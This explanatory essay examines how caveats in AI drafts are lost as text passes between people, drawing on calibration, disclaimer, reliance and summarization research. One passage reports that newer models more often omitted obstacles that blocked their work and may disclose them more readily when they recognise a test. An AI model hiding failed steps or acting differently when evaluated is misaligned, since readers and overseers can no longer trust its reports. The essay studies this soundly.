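# How caveats are lost when AI-generated work passes between people in organizations

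## What a caveat is and how it can be lost between an AI draft and a decision

People in companies, hospitals and government offices now use AI systems to write first drafts of much of what they send one another, from market research to meeting notes. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Often one person reads the draft first and another acts on it. For example, an analyst copies a paragraph into an email, a manager puts one line of the email on a slide, and a board bases its decision on that line. A handoff is each step where information or work moves from one person, team or system to the next.

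A caveat is any statement that limits how far a reader should rely on a claim. Much research on language models examines how a model can produce such statements and whether they are accurate. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead surveys propagation, which is what happens to a sign of uncertainty when it passes to a new user, takes a new form or is used for a new decision. The paper distinguishes propagation from estimation (how a system produces the sign), calibration (adjusting the stated uncertainty to match actual outcomes) and communication (making the sign understandable to a person). Even when a system does those three well, the caveat can fail to reach the person who makes the decision.

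### Kinds of caveat

The most familiar kind of caveat is a likelihood, the chance that a claim is true. A writer can give it as a number or with a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "probably" that weakens the claim. A caveat can also be a scope limit, which names the cases, people, dates or conditions the claim covers, or a source note, which describes the evidence for the claim and how good it is.

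Suppose two forecasts both put the chance of an on-time delivery at 70%, but one is based on five years of the supplier's delivery records and the other on a couple of magazine articles. A single phone call to the factory could reasonably change the second forecast a lot but the first hardly at all. A reader who receives only the number cannot tell which forecast it came from.

A caveat can report an unmade check, meaning that the writer did not or could not verify something, for example because a file would not open or a database was out of date. It can record dissent, meaning that someone qualified to judge disagrees, as some US intelligence agencies did within the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. It can also be a boilerplate disclaimer, a standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes" that is the same whatever the claim.

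### An invented example

The manufacturer, the supplier and every figure in this example are invented. A purchasing analyst asks an AI system whether a supplier can fill an order in time, and the answer then passes to three more people in turn.

| Text | Writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | AI system | "The supplier will probably (about 70%) deliver 10,000 units by 1 May. This rests on two trade articles and one customer's report. I could not open the supplier's latest accounts. The forecast excludes one plant." |
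| Email | Purchasing analyst | "I think they'll probably deliver the 10,000 units by 1 May, going by the trade press and customer feedback. That excludes one plant. Fuller note attached." |
| Slide | Head of purchasing | "Supplier: price fixed and delivery on track for 1 May" |
| Board paper | Finance office | "The supplier will deliver by 1 May." |

Nobody in the chain lied. The analyst shortened a note for a busy superior and attached the original. The head of purchasing had a signed quotation for the price and a favourable email about the date. The finance office had a slide that gave no reason for doubt. Yet a forecast with a three-in-ten chance of failure became an unqualified promise, and five different things happened to its caveats on the way.

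### Five kinds of loss

The simplest way to lose a caveat is to delete it. The note that one plant was excluded is in the email but not on the slide, so a forecast about some of the supplier's plants becomes a forecast about the whole supplier. An overgeneralization is a claim in a summary that is broader than the claim in the original text, and deleting a scope limit is the quickest way to produce one.

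Weakening leaves the caveat in place but makes it limit the claim less. "Probably (about 70%)" becomes "probably", which one reader may take for 55% and another for 90%. "Two trade articles and one customer's report" becomes "the trade press and customer feedback", which could also describe fifty articles and a survey. Weakening is easy to miss because anyone who checks the email for a hedge and a source will find both. It also contributes to certainty distortion, a change in how sure a text sounds when someone rewrites it. Certainty distortion can also make a text sound less sure. A nervous analyst might have written that the supplier "could conceivably" deliver by May, and the board would then have had too little confidence in the date.

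The slide shows merging, in which a writer combines several claims into one and loses the caveats on the less certain claim. The price was based on a signed quotation and the delivery date on a forecast. "Price fixed and delivery on track" states both with equal confidence, so the reader cannot tell that the price is much more reliable than the date.

With separation, the caveat still exists in an appendix or an earlier email, but the reader who needs it does not have it in view. This happens to the caveat about the unopened accounts when the analyst sends her email, though the head of purchasing could still find it by opening the attachment. Organizations often hold information this way. Drawing on older work about attention and hierarchy, *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) argues that the people who decide may be unable to reach what another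 part of the organization knows, or may lack the ability to interpret it or the resources to use it. Time is one such resource, since opening one attachment takes a minute and a board member may have forty papers to read. Separation can be hard to distinguish from deletion, because the original file nearly always survives on somebody's drive. A workable test is whether the text in front of the reader points to anything further. The analyst's email is a case of separation because it points to the attachment, while the board paper counts as deletion because it has no such pointer.

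The fifth thing lost is the fact that an AI system wrote the text. The words "I think" conceal it. For any sign of uncertainty, Xia and colleagues distinguish the party whose uncertainty it expresses from the party who uses it, and either can change without the other. In the draft, "probably" expresses a language model's estimate, but the head of purchasing takes it for the judgment of a colleague who has dealt with suppliers for years. He might ask the colleague whom she had spoken to, whereas if he knew the estimate came from a model, he would want to know whether the two trade articles exist and concern this supplier. Provenance metadata, machine-readable data recording where a text came from and what was done to it, is one attempt to keep a record of the AI's role with the text.

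The survey also describes a purchasing case, which ends roughly where the supplier case begins. A staff member asks an AI assistant whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. The assistant retrieves policy passages that cover employees but contain little on contractors. It first uses its low confidence internally, to choose between answering and escalating. If the support remains weak, it shows her a warning: "Policy coverage for contractor exceptions appears incomplete; human review recommended." Even when the system works well, the caveat changes from one about the quality of a draft answer to one about whether the decision can go ahead. The system doesn't control what she then writes to her manager, and Xia and colleagues list how people and organizations take up such warnings as one of five open research problems. They also observe that if a signal disappears between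 two components of the system, no later governance by people can restore it. Similarly, the finance office can't recover a caveat that the slide omitted unless someone goes back to the draft.

### Why people pass on conclusions without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), a founding text of management research, James March and Herbert Simon called what the analyst did "uncertainty absorption", which means passing on the conclusion drawn from evidence in place of the evidence. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, found 5,168 journal articles that cite the book, and also found that scholars have picked selectively from its ideas. Few of them have tested its assertions against data, so uncertainty absorption is best taken as a careful description of office life, without any estimate of how often caveats go missing.

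Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, quote March and Simon's central passages on how someone draws inferences from evidence and passes those on "instead of the evidence itself". In March and Simon's example, a clerk or analyst turns a stack of completed questionnaires into a statistical table. Whoever receives the table can test it for internal consistency or compare it with other reports, but can hardly judge whether it is correct. They have to trust the editing and, if they accept the table at all, "accept it pretty much as it stands". How they read it depends on how far they trust the source and what they know of its biases.

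Condensing evidence saves effort because people can take in only so much, and no large organization could do without it. Hansen and Borch read March and Simon as claiming only that evidence is more practical to convey in condensed form, not that the recipient could never have understood the original. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, summarises March and Simon's view that managers are short of time, information and reasoning power, and generally take the first acceptable option. The Nautilus Institute's *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit* cites Anthony Downs, an economist who studied bureaucracies, on how the number of people an official can hear from in a given period varies inversely with the average length of their messages. An executive with an hour to read can take in six ten-minute notes or thirty two-minute ones, and every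 caveat a writer keeps uses up some of that hour.

The same dependence gives power to whoever writes the summary. Perrow infers from March and Simon's account of decisions that if managers work from a limited set of premises, anyone who controls those premises can steer the decision without giving an order. He counts an organization's vocabulary as one means of control, since it highlights some kinds of information and screens out others. "On track" is a phrase of that sort. The head of purchasing gave the board no instruction, but he determined which facts it would reason from, and these did not include the possibility of a late delivery. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson describes a related theory that a department's power comes from the combination of its ability to cope with uncertainty, the difficulty of replacing it and its centrality to other people's work. A purchasing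 office meets all three conditions if it turns unclear supplier news into definite dates for everyone else and nobody can bypass it. A person can hold this power without bad faith, and without noticing, because it comes with the job of summarising.

Some experts leave uncertainty out because they feel that an explicit figure conveys more precision than the evidence warrants, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. The analyst might have cut "about 70%" for that reason, doubting that a language model's estimates are precise enough to distinguish 70% from 60%. The motive is respectable, but the article also notes that decision-makers who do not learn how strong the evidence is must guess, and they may guess wrong.

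When an AI system writes the first draft, it absorbs uncertainty before any employee touches the text. The system turns two articles and a customer's report into a percentage, so the analyst, like the person holding the statistical table, receives a result without the evidence behind it. Hansen and Borch found something similar in finance, drawing on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people applying machine learning to trading, investment or risk. The models turned noisy market data into usable predictions but also introduced a new uncertainty, because their users often could not explain how a model had reached its answer. The parallel is loose, since those were mostly predictive models and not systems that write prose. But it does show why the source note in an AI draft is more useful than it looks, since the note gives the analyst a way back to the evidence.

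A summary can leave out the evidence and still keep the caveats, though, as a statistical table does when it includes a margin of error. The finance office could have written "70% likely by 1 May, on thin evidence", which would have told the board the odds and how weak the evidence was without making it read both articles. That is eight words, only one more than the sentence the office did write, so lack of space explains less of the loss than one might suppose.

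### When a caveat can go

Some caveats should be dropped. A boilerplate disclaimer appears under sound and shaky claims alike, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Still, if "AI can make mistakes" had stayed at the foot of the email, the head of purchasing would at least have known that an AI system was involved. Other caveats go out of date. If the analyst manages to open the accounts the next morning and finds them healthy, she should replace the warning about them with what she found. Others are irrelevant to the decision. If the excluded plant makes only parts that the manufacturer never buys, the board doesn't need to hear about it.

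Losing a caveat therefore matters if the next reader would have decided differently with it. Suppose a late delivery would cost the manufacturer €200,000 in idle production, and a backup order that removes the risk costs €40,000. A board that knows of the 30% chance of lateness expects to lose €60,000 without the backup, so it buys the backup. A board that reads "will deliver" puts the chance near zero and doesn't buy it. If the backup cost €90,000 instead, neither board would buy it, and losing the caveat would do no harm. In general, the backup is worth buying when its price divided by the cost of lateness is below the chance of lateness. Losing the caveat therefore changes the decision only when that ratio falls between the chance the reader assumes without the caveat and the chance the caveat gives, which here are roughly 0 and 0.3.

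"Decide" must include deciding to ask, wait or check. The unopened accounts do not change the 70%, but a board that knew about them could have had someone phone the supplier for a copy. "Decide" must also include choosing the words for the next handoff. Otherwise, an intermediary who only passes things along could never fail the test.

A changed decision is not always worse, and a kept caveat can mislead. Medical Xpress' *No news is better news* (2011) reported experiments by the Brown University psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, in which people who received weak evidence for a prediction could rate it as less likely than people who received no evidence. The evidence favoured the prediction, so it should not have lowered anyone's confidence. Similarly, a board member who reads that the forecast rests partly on one customer's report might mark the supplier down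 more than the report warrants. The remedy is probably to keep the source note with the 70% figure, so that she has less to infer.

The harder problem is that the person who cuts a caveat seldom knows what it would have changed. The analyst does not know what a backup order costs, and the finance office does not know that there was ever a percentage. People the writer did not have in mind also read the text. The board may have had good reason to ignore the risk of a late delivery, but in April a production planner may read the sentence about 1 May in the same board paper and schedule the night shift around it.

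## The AI draft and its first reader

The draft in the supplier example included a likelihood, a source note, a mention of a check that hadn't been done and a limit on its scope. Many real drafts have fewer caveats, and the ones they have can be wrong. If the supplier's real chance of delivering on time is 50%, everyone who carefully copies "about 70%" into the next document spreads the error. Even an accurate caveat doesn't help if the first reader, here the purchasing analyst, doesn't notice or understand it.

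### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its forecasts come true. If it gives each of many deliveries a 70% chance of arriving on time, about 70% of them should. One delivery can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for either outcome.

Suppose an AI system makes 200 delivery forecasts. It gives 100 of them a 90% chance, and 70 of those come true. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance, and 55 come true. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by 5. Researchers often summarize these gaps as the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. In this example, it is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.05, or 0.125. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

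Poor calibration can mislead the board even when nobody removes a caveat. A late delivery would cost €200,000, so a 30% chance of one means an expected loss of €60,000, and the board was right to decline the €90,000 backup order. But if only half of the deliveries that the system rates as 70% likely to arrive on time do so, the expected loss is €100,000, and the board should have bought the backup.

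A system can also be calibrated but useless. If 70% of the manufacturer's deliveries arrive on time, a system that gives every delivery a 70% chance has a calibration error of 0, but it can't help anyone tell a reliable supplier from an unreliable one. To do that, it must give higher probabilities to the deliveries that arrive on time than to those that don't. Researchers call this ability discrimination.

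### Internal and expressed confidence

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then choosing one. Someone with access to those probabilities can measure the model's internal confidence by looking at how much probability it gave to the answer it chose. Another way to measure internal confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and see how much the answers agree.

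The "about 70%" in a draft is expressed confidence. The model generates it as text, just as it generates the supplier's name, and the figure need not match the model's internal probabilities, which the analyst usually doesn't see.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 openly available models stated in their answers with the probability each model had assigned to the option it picked. The models answered questions from eight tasks with fixed options, such as judging whether two questions mean the same, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. When the researchers averaged over whole tasks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. The second figure matters more to the analyst,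 who is asking about a single supplier.

Part of the reason is that many models gave nearly the same rating to everything, often 8 or 10, so the ratings couldn't show which answers were shaky. The paper also found that remarks placed before the question, such as approval or criticism, could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities. An analyst could therefore get a higher confidence rating by changing her tone, with no new evidence about the supplier.

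Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests as chat assistants do, had an expected calibration error of 0.287 on their stated ratings, against 0.191 for models without that training. Their stated confidence therefore differed from their accuracy by nearly 29 percentage points on average, which could reverse many purchasing decisions. On two tasks with free-form answers, which are closer to a written draft, instruction-tuned models usually showed a stronger link between stated and internal confidence, but that doesn't make the stated figures accurate. None of the 30 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact numbers may not apply to the systems that offices now use.

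Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning had the opposite effect. In their tests on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, tuning consistently improved the calibration of the confidence that models expressed but worsened the calibration of their internal confidence. The two papers used different prompts and languages, so it is unclear which way the effect runs in a given office system. But both give reason to distrust a stated number. Terranova and colleagues found that internal probabilities were the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges in words, and finally stated numbers. A hedge such as "probably" may therefore be a more reliable caveat than a figure such as "70%".

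Some researchers study a narrower property called faithful calibration, which is whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is true. The benchmark *MetaFaith* (2025) found that faithful calibration diverges from calibration against the facts. For example, a model that has 95% internal confidence in a false claim and writes "almost certainly" is faithful but wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, stated and internal confidence moved together on a task about humorous misspellings of names, although accuracy was relatively low.

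*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sets out the usual score for a single response:

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

L is the number of sentences. For each sentence s, dec(s) is how certain the wording sounds to people and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in the sentence, both from 0 to 1. In a five-sentence draft, suppose wording and confidence match exactly in four sentences. The fifth, "The supplier will deliver by 1 May", has a dec of 1.0 but a conf of 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.5/5, or 0.9, which is high because it averages over the whole draft. If somebody forwards only the fifth sentence, the recipient sees a claim that sounds much more certain than the model's internal confidence supports.

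Doubt can also be lost between a model's reasoning and its answer. Some models write a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working text, before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the measurement of faithful confidence to these traces. If the disagreement between the trade articles appears in the trace but not in the answer, the caveat is already lost before the analyst copies the answer.

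### Caveats missing from the draft

Language models often leave out hedges unless someone asks for them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that answers generated in preparation for its experiment, without special instructions, lacked words such as "might" and "possibly". The researchers had to use further prompts to add phrases such as "It is not clear". Their prompts concerned claims for fact-checking, where an unhedged answer is sometimes right, so the observation alone doesn't show that the models were overconfident.

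The decline of medical disclaimers is better measured. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025. In spring 2025 they asked each model 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, repeating each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it included an explicit warning that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

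Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model put a disclaimer on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. The 2025 figure is the average of four models, two of which gave no disclaimers at all. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, though many readers would take it as a warning.

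They report a similar fall for answers about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their own results. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, put disclaimers on 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. With that model included, the 2025 average is about 10%, roughly half the 2023 figure.

It is unclear whether the decline does harm. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones tended to give fewer disclaimers, and a standard sentence about not being a doctor does little to help a patient judge whether an answer is right. But Sharma and colleagues argue that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, and that a patient may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's. Their study did not measure hedges, scope limits or source notes, so it can't show whether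 these more useful caveats also declined.

It is more serious when an AI doesn't report that it failed to make a check, because the reader often has no other way to find out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, covers this on a page titled "Blocker Deception".

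In the supplier example, this would remove "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts" from the draft. An analyst who doubts a 70% forecast can question it, but a draft that doesn't mention the accounts looks the same whether the system read them, failed to open them or never looked for them. To find out which, she would have to know the accounts existed and ask about them.

Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that whoever configures an office system has some control over whether it discloses failed steps. But the tests may understate how often models omit them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than its predecessor did, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If the model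 discloses obstacles more readily when it recognises a test, it would omit them more often in ordinary work.

### How readers respond to hedged answers

Research on automation separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, what a person does. The analyst might feel uneasy about the draft and forward it anyway. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations with AI systems show what people typed next but rarely what they believed or later decided. Evidence about reliance therefore comes mainly from controlled experiments.

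Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident AI answers with answers containing hedges such as "I'm not sure". According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer of the answers. So readers notice at least some hedges and act on them. Confident wording can lead people to rely on AI too much, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) shows that this also happens in languages other than English.

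Lower acceptance is useful only if readers reject mainly wrong answers, though. Suppose a system gives ten answers, of which seven are correct. A reader who rejects the three wrong ones has gained from the hedges, but a reader who rejects three at random will reject, on average, about two correct answers and one wrong one. The benefit depends on whether hedges appear mainly on wrong answers and whether the reader can do better than the system on those answers.

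The second condition can fail. *Referential Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people learned how confident an AI system was but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. The analyst is in this position if she can only read the same two trade articles, but if she can phone the factory, she can use a hedge to decide when a call is worthwhile.

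Source notes have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments suggesting that access to sources can help people spot incorrect answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though the sources gave weak support. A note such as "This rests on two trade articles and one customer's report" could therefore reassure an analyst who is glad to see any sources. The note helps her only if she notices how few sources there are or opens them.

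### What number a probability word stands for

A reader can notice a hedge, take it seriously and still get the wrong probability from it. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, later recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, while a policy official who read the estimate had assumed a much lower one. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is one anecdote about a handful of officials, but it shows that even people who approve the same sentence can disagree about the probability it expresses.

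Terranova and colleagues argue that people's understanding of hedges is fuzzy and varies between languages, so no single number can represent what a phrase conveys. A better description of "probably" would be a spread, with many readers near 70% and some well above or below. In an international company, a caveat could therefore change strength when a colleague translates it word for word, or even when someone reads it in a second language. The researchers also found that the models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages.

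Putting a number beside the word, as the supplier draft did, seems right as long as someone compares the system's past numbers with what happened. Readers understand numbers more consistently than words, but stated numbers were the worst calibrated measure in Terranova and colleagues' tests of models.

### Two experiments on clinical handoffs

Two experiments from hospitals give more detail on how a first reader takes over someone else's uncertain conclusion. They used descriptions of patients that one clinician passes to another, not AI drafts, so they are evidence about how people read wording in general.

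Simpkin and colleagues (2019) gave students at a large US medical school one of four randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical handoff from an emergency department to a hospital ward. One version called the presumed condition a "diagnosis", one called it a "hypothesis", and one gave it a "probability of 60%". The last called it a "working diagnosis" and added a short list of alternatives. The students then answered questions about their anxiety over uncertainty, on a scale from 5 to 30, and about how certain they thought the emergency doctor's conclusion was.

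| Wording | Mean anxiety score | Difference from "diagnosis" |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnosis" | 15.5 | – |
| "Hypothesis" | 19.2 | Statistically significant |
| "Probability of 60%" | 17.2 | Not significant |
| "Working diagnosis" | 16.0 | Not significant |

The word "hypothesis" made the students more anxious, but none of the wordings changed how uncertain they judged the case to be. Students who read that the probability was 60% were no more likely than the others to think, for example, that the patient needed more tests. On its face, this result counts against the idea that a better word will convey a caveat to the next person.

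The result has other possible explanations. Medical students may already know that an emergency department's diagnosis is provisional, in which case the word "diagnosis" conveyed much of the same doubt. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest change in judgment. And the anxiety questions were general, such as whether the student usually feels anxious when unsure of a diagnosis, so a higher score is not quite a measure of worry about this patient. Still, the result suggests that a hedge can make readers uncomfortable without making them better informed. If so, the next writer has some reason to replace the hedge with a calmer word, although the participants did not write a further handoff.

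A 2025 experiment with clinicians at two academic emergency departments varied the sign-out, the account that one shift gives the next. Some versions referred broadly to laboratory tests, while others named each test. The patients were also at different stages of care, such as awaiting results or undergoing treatment. Naming the tests made no significant difference to how often clinicians diagnosed correctly or how confident they were, but the stage of care significantly affected both. Clinicians were correct in 33% of middle-stage cases, with an average confidence of 48.9%, and in 60% of late-stage cases, with an average confidence of 64.1%. The pattern held for trainees and senior doctors.

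If their confidence scores can be read as probabilities, the clinicians were overconfident by about 16 percentage points in the middle-stage cases and by about 4 in the late-stage ones. Their confidence was 15 points lower in the less complete middle-stage cases, but their accuracy was 27 points lower. So readers may sense that something is unfinished and still not allow enough for it.

The experiment does not show that explicit caveats are useless, because naming the tests adds detail without stating a doubt. It also does not show that a label such as "results pending" would improve accuracy by itself, since clinicians in middle-stage cases also had less information to work with. The authors still suggest acknowledging the stage of care at sign-out, which seems sensible. An AI draft could similarly open with "Preliminary: accounts not yet checked". The analyst would then know what to check,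 whereas the word "hypothesis" would only give her a reason to be less sure.

### Do uniform disclaimers teach readers to delete caveats?

A common worry is that readers who see a boilerplate disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" on every answer will learn that it never helps and stop reading it, then stop reading other caveats too, and eventually cut them all when forwarding a draft.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are shaky. If all 100 have a disclaimer, an answer with a disclaimer still has a 20% chance of being shaky, so the reader has learned nothing. If the disclaimer appears on only 12 of the shaky answers and 16 of the 80 sound ones, then 12 of the 28 answers with a disclaimer are shaky, or 43%. This selective disclaimer is far from perfect, but it is worth reading because it more than doubles the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is shaky.

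Real disclaimers have fallen somewhere in between. Sharma and colleagues found that models put more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall and to 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Those disclaimers indicated something about how serious the case was, but not how likely the answer was to be wrong. The stated ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were sometimes closer to boilerplate, since readers can hardly tell answers apart by their ratings when a model rates nearly all of them 8 or 10.

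The rest of the argument goes well beyond these measurements. Sharma and colleagues examined what models wrote, not how people read it. Kim and colleagues found that hedges lower acceptance, so people had not learned to ignore every caveat. Ignoring a familiar sentence is also different from deleting an unfamiliar one. An analyst might skip "AI can make mistakes" for years and still stop at "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts", because it is specific and new to her. A direct test would give two groups a long run of answers, with the same disclaimer on every answer for the first group and only on shaky answers for the second. Everyone would then be asked to forward a draft that contains a specific caveat. If the argument is right, the first group should drop that caveat more often.

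Boilerplate disclaimers can also disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. Chat products often display the warning below the conversation rather than in the answer, so an analyst who copies a paragraph of the answer into an email doesn't copy the warning.

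## What models drop when they summarise or paraphrase

In the supplier example, the analyst shortened the AI draft herself. She could as easily have asked a chatbot to cut it to two lines for her boss, and a second model would then have determined which words stayed. Researchers have tested how models shorten text in some detail, but mostly on scientific and medical writing and hardly at all on memos like hers.

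### How a summary strengthens a claim

A summary can make a claim stronger without getting any fact wrong. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines how models widen the scope of research findings. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models change how sure a sentence sounds. The pairs below are shortened from the two papers' data.

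| Change | Original | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers disappear | Dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, "was superior to placebo" over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
| Past becomes present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
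| A finding becomes advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider" more formal designs |
| "May" becomes "is" | Happiness after a birth "may be strongest when the event is first experienced" | It "is strongest during the first experience" |

When a summary drops numbers, it often leaves a bare plural, a noun such as "orders" with nothing before it to show how many. If "11 of the 14 orders we checked arrived on time" becomes "orders arrive on time", the reader can't tell whether that means all orders, most of them or just the usual case. Linguists call such statements generics. The dulaglutide summary generalises a drug trial's result in the same way, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

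The small change of tense from "did not" to "does not" turns a finding about the people in one trial into a claim about coffee drinkers in general. Turning the finding into advice changes it even more, because a recommendation depends on downsides and alternatives that the researchers may never have studied, and they may have avoided giving one for that reason.

A summary can keep a hedge but lose a limit on scope. If everyone in a drug trial was a man over 60, "The drug may help patients" keeps the "may" but leaves out whom the drug was tested on. A summary can also lose the hedge and keep the scope limit, which matters when the two papers seem to disagree about temperature.

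### Broader claims in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. Of these, 4,300 condensed the abstracts of 200 papers, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 condensed 100 full medical articles.

Two coders then read the results stated in each text and marked the text as "generalized" if it contained at least one generic, one result in the present tense or one recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who did not know the source of each summary, checked 100 texts and mostly agreed with the first two (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

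Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so ratios of odds can look enormous. The paper's figure for LLaMA 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, is 39. In plain counts, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion and 89 of the model's 100 summaries did, which is about four and a half times as many. The counts for all ten models are easier to compare:

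| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The spread between models is much larger than the average effect, so "AI summaries overgeneralize" is a poor guide to any particular product. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts and recommend them for summarising science. That is fair for Claude 2. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the originals contained, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that did differ. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude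 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither met the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025 for that analysis. It would be safer for a buyer to conclude that the later Claude models drifted less than most of their rivals than to conclude that they did not drift.

Models sometimes narrowed a claim instead, but rarely. Under the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

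Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with the summaries that medical experts write for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts. Summaries by specialists for specialists are also a demanding benchmark, and press officers' summaries would probably be an easier one.

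These figures all measure departure from the source, so they don't show that the broader claims were false. Coffee may well have no effect on early heartbeats in general, and scientists often write generics themselves. By subtraction, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals already had a generalized conclusion, which left little for a summary to broaden. The result therefore rests mainly on medical abstracts, whose journals tend to prefer the past tense. Still, someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what its authors concluded, and a broader claim misreports that even if it is true.

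### Do newer models still do it?

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models from 2026, and the ten models they tested are now old. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how easily people leave out which model a study tested. In its hypothetical case, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Anyone who cites Peters and Chin-Yee for a claim about today's chatbots makes the same mistake.

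In the test, newer models usually did worse than older ones from the same company, though ChatGPT-4.5 improved on ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is part of the reason, since raters may prefer confident, broad answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible explanation. Language models in that survey rated generic scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. A model that treats generics as good scientific style would probably use more of them, but the survey didn't test summaries.

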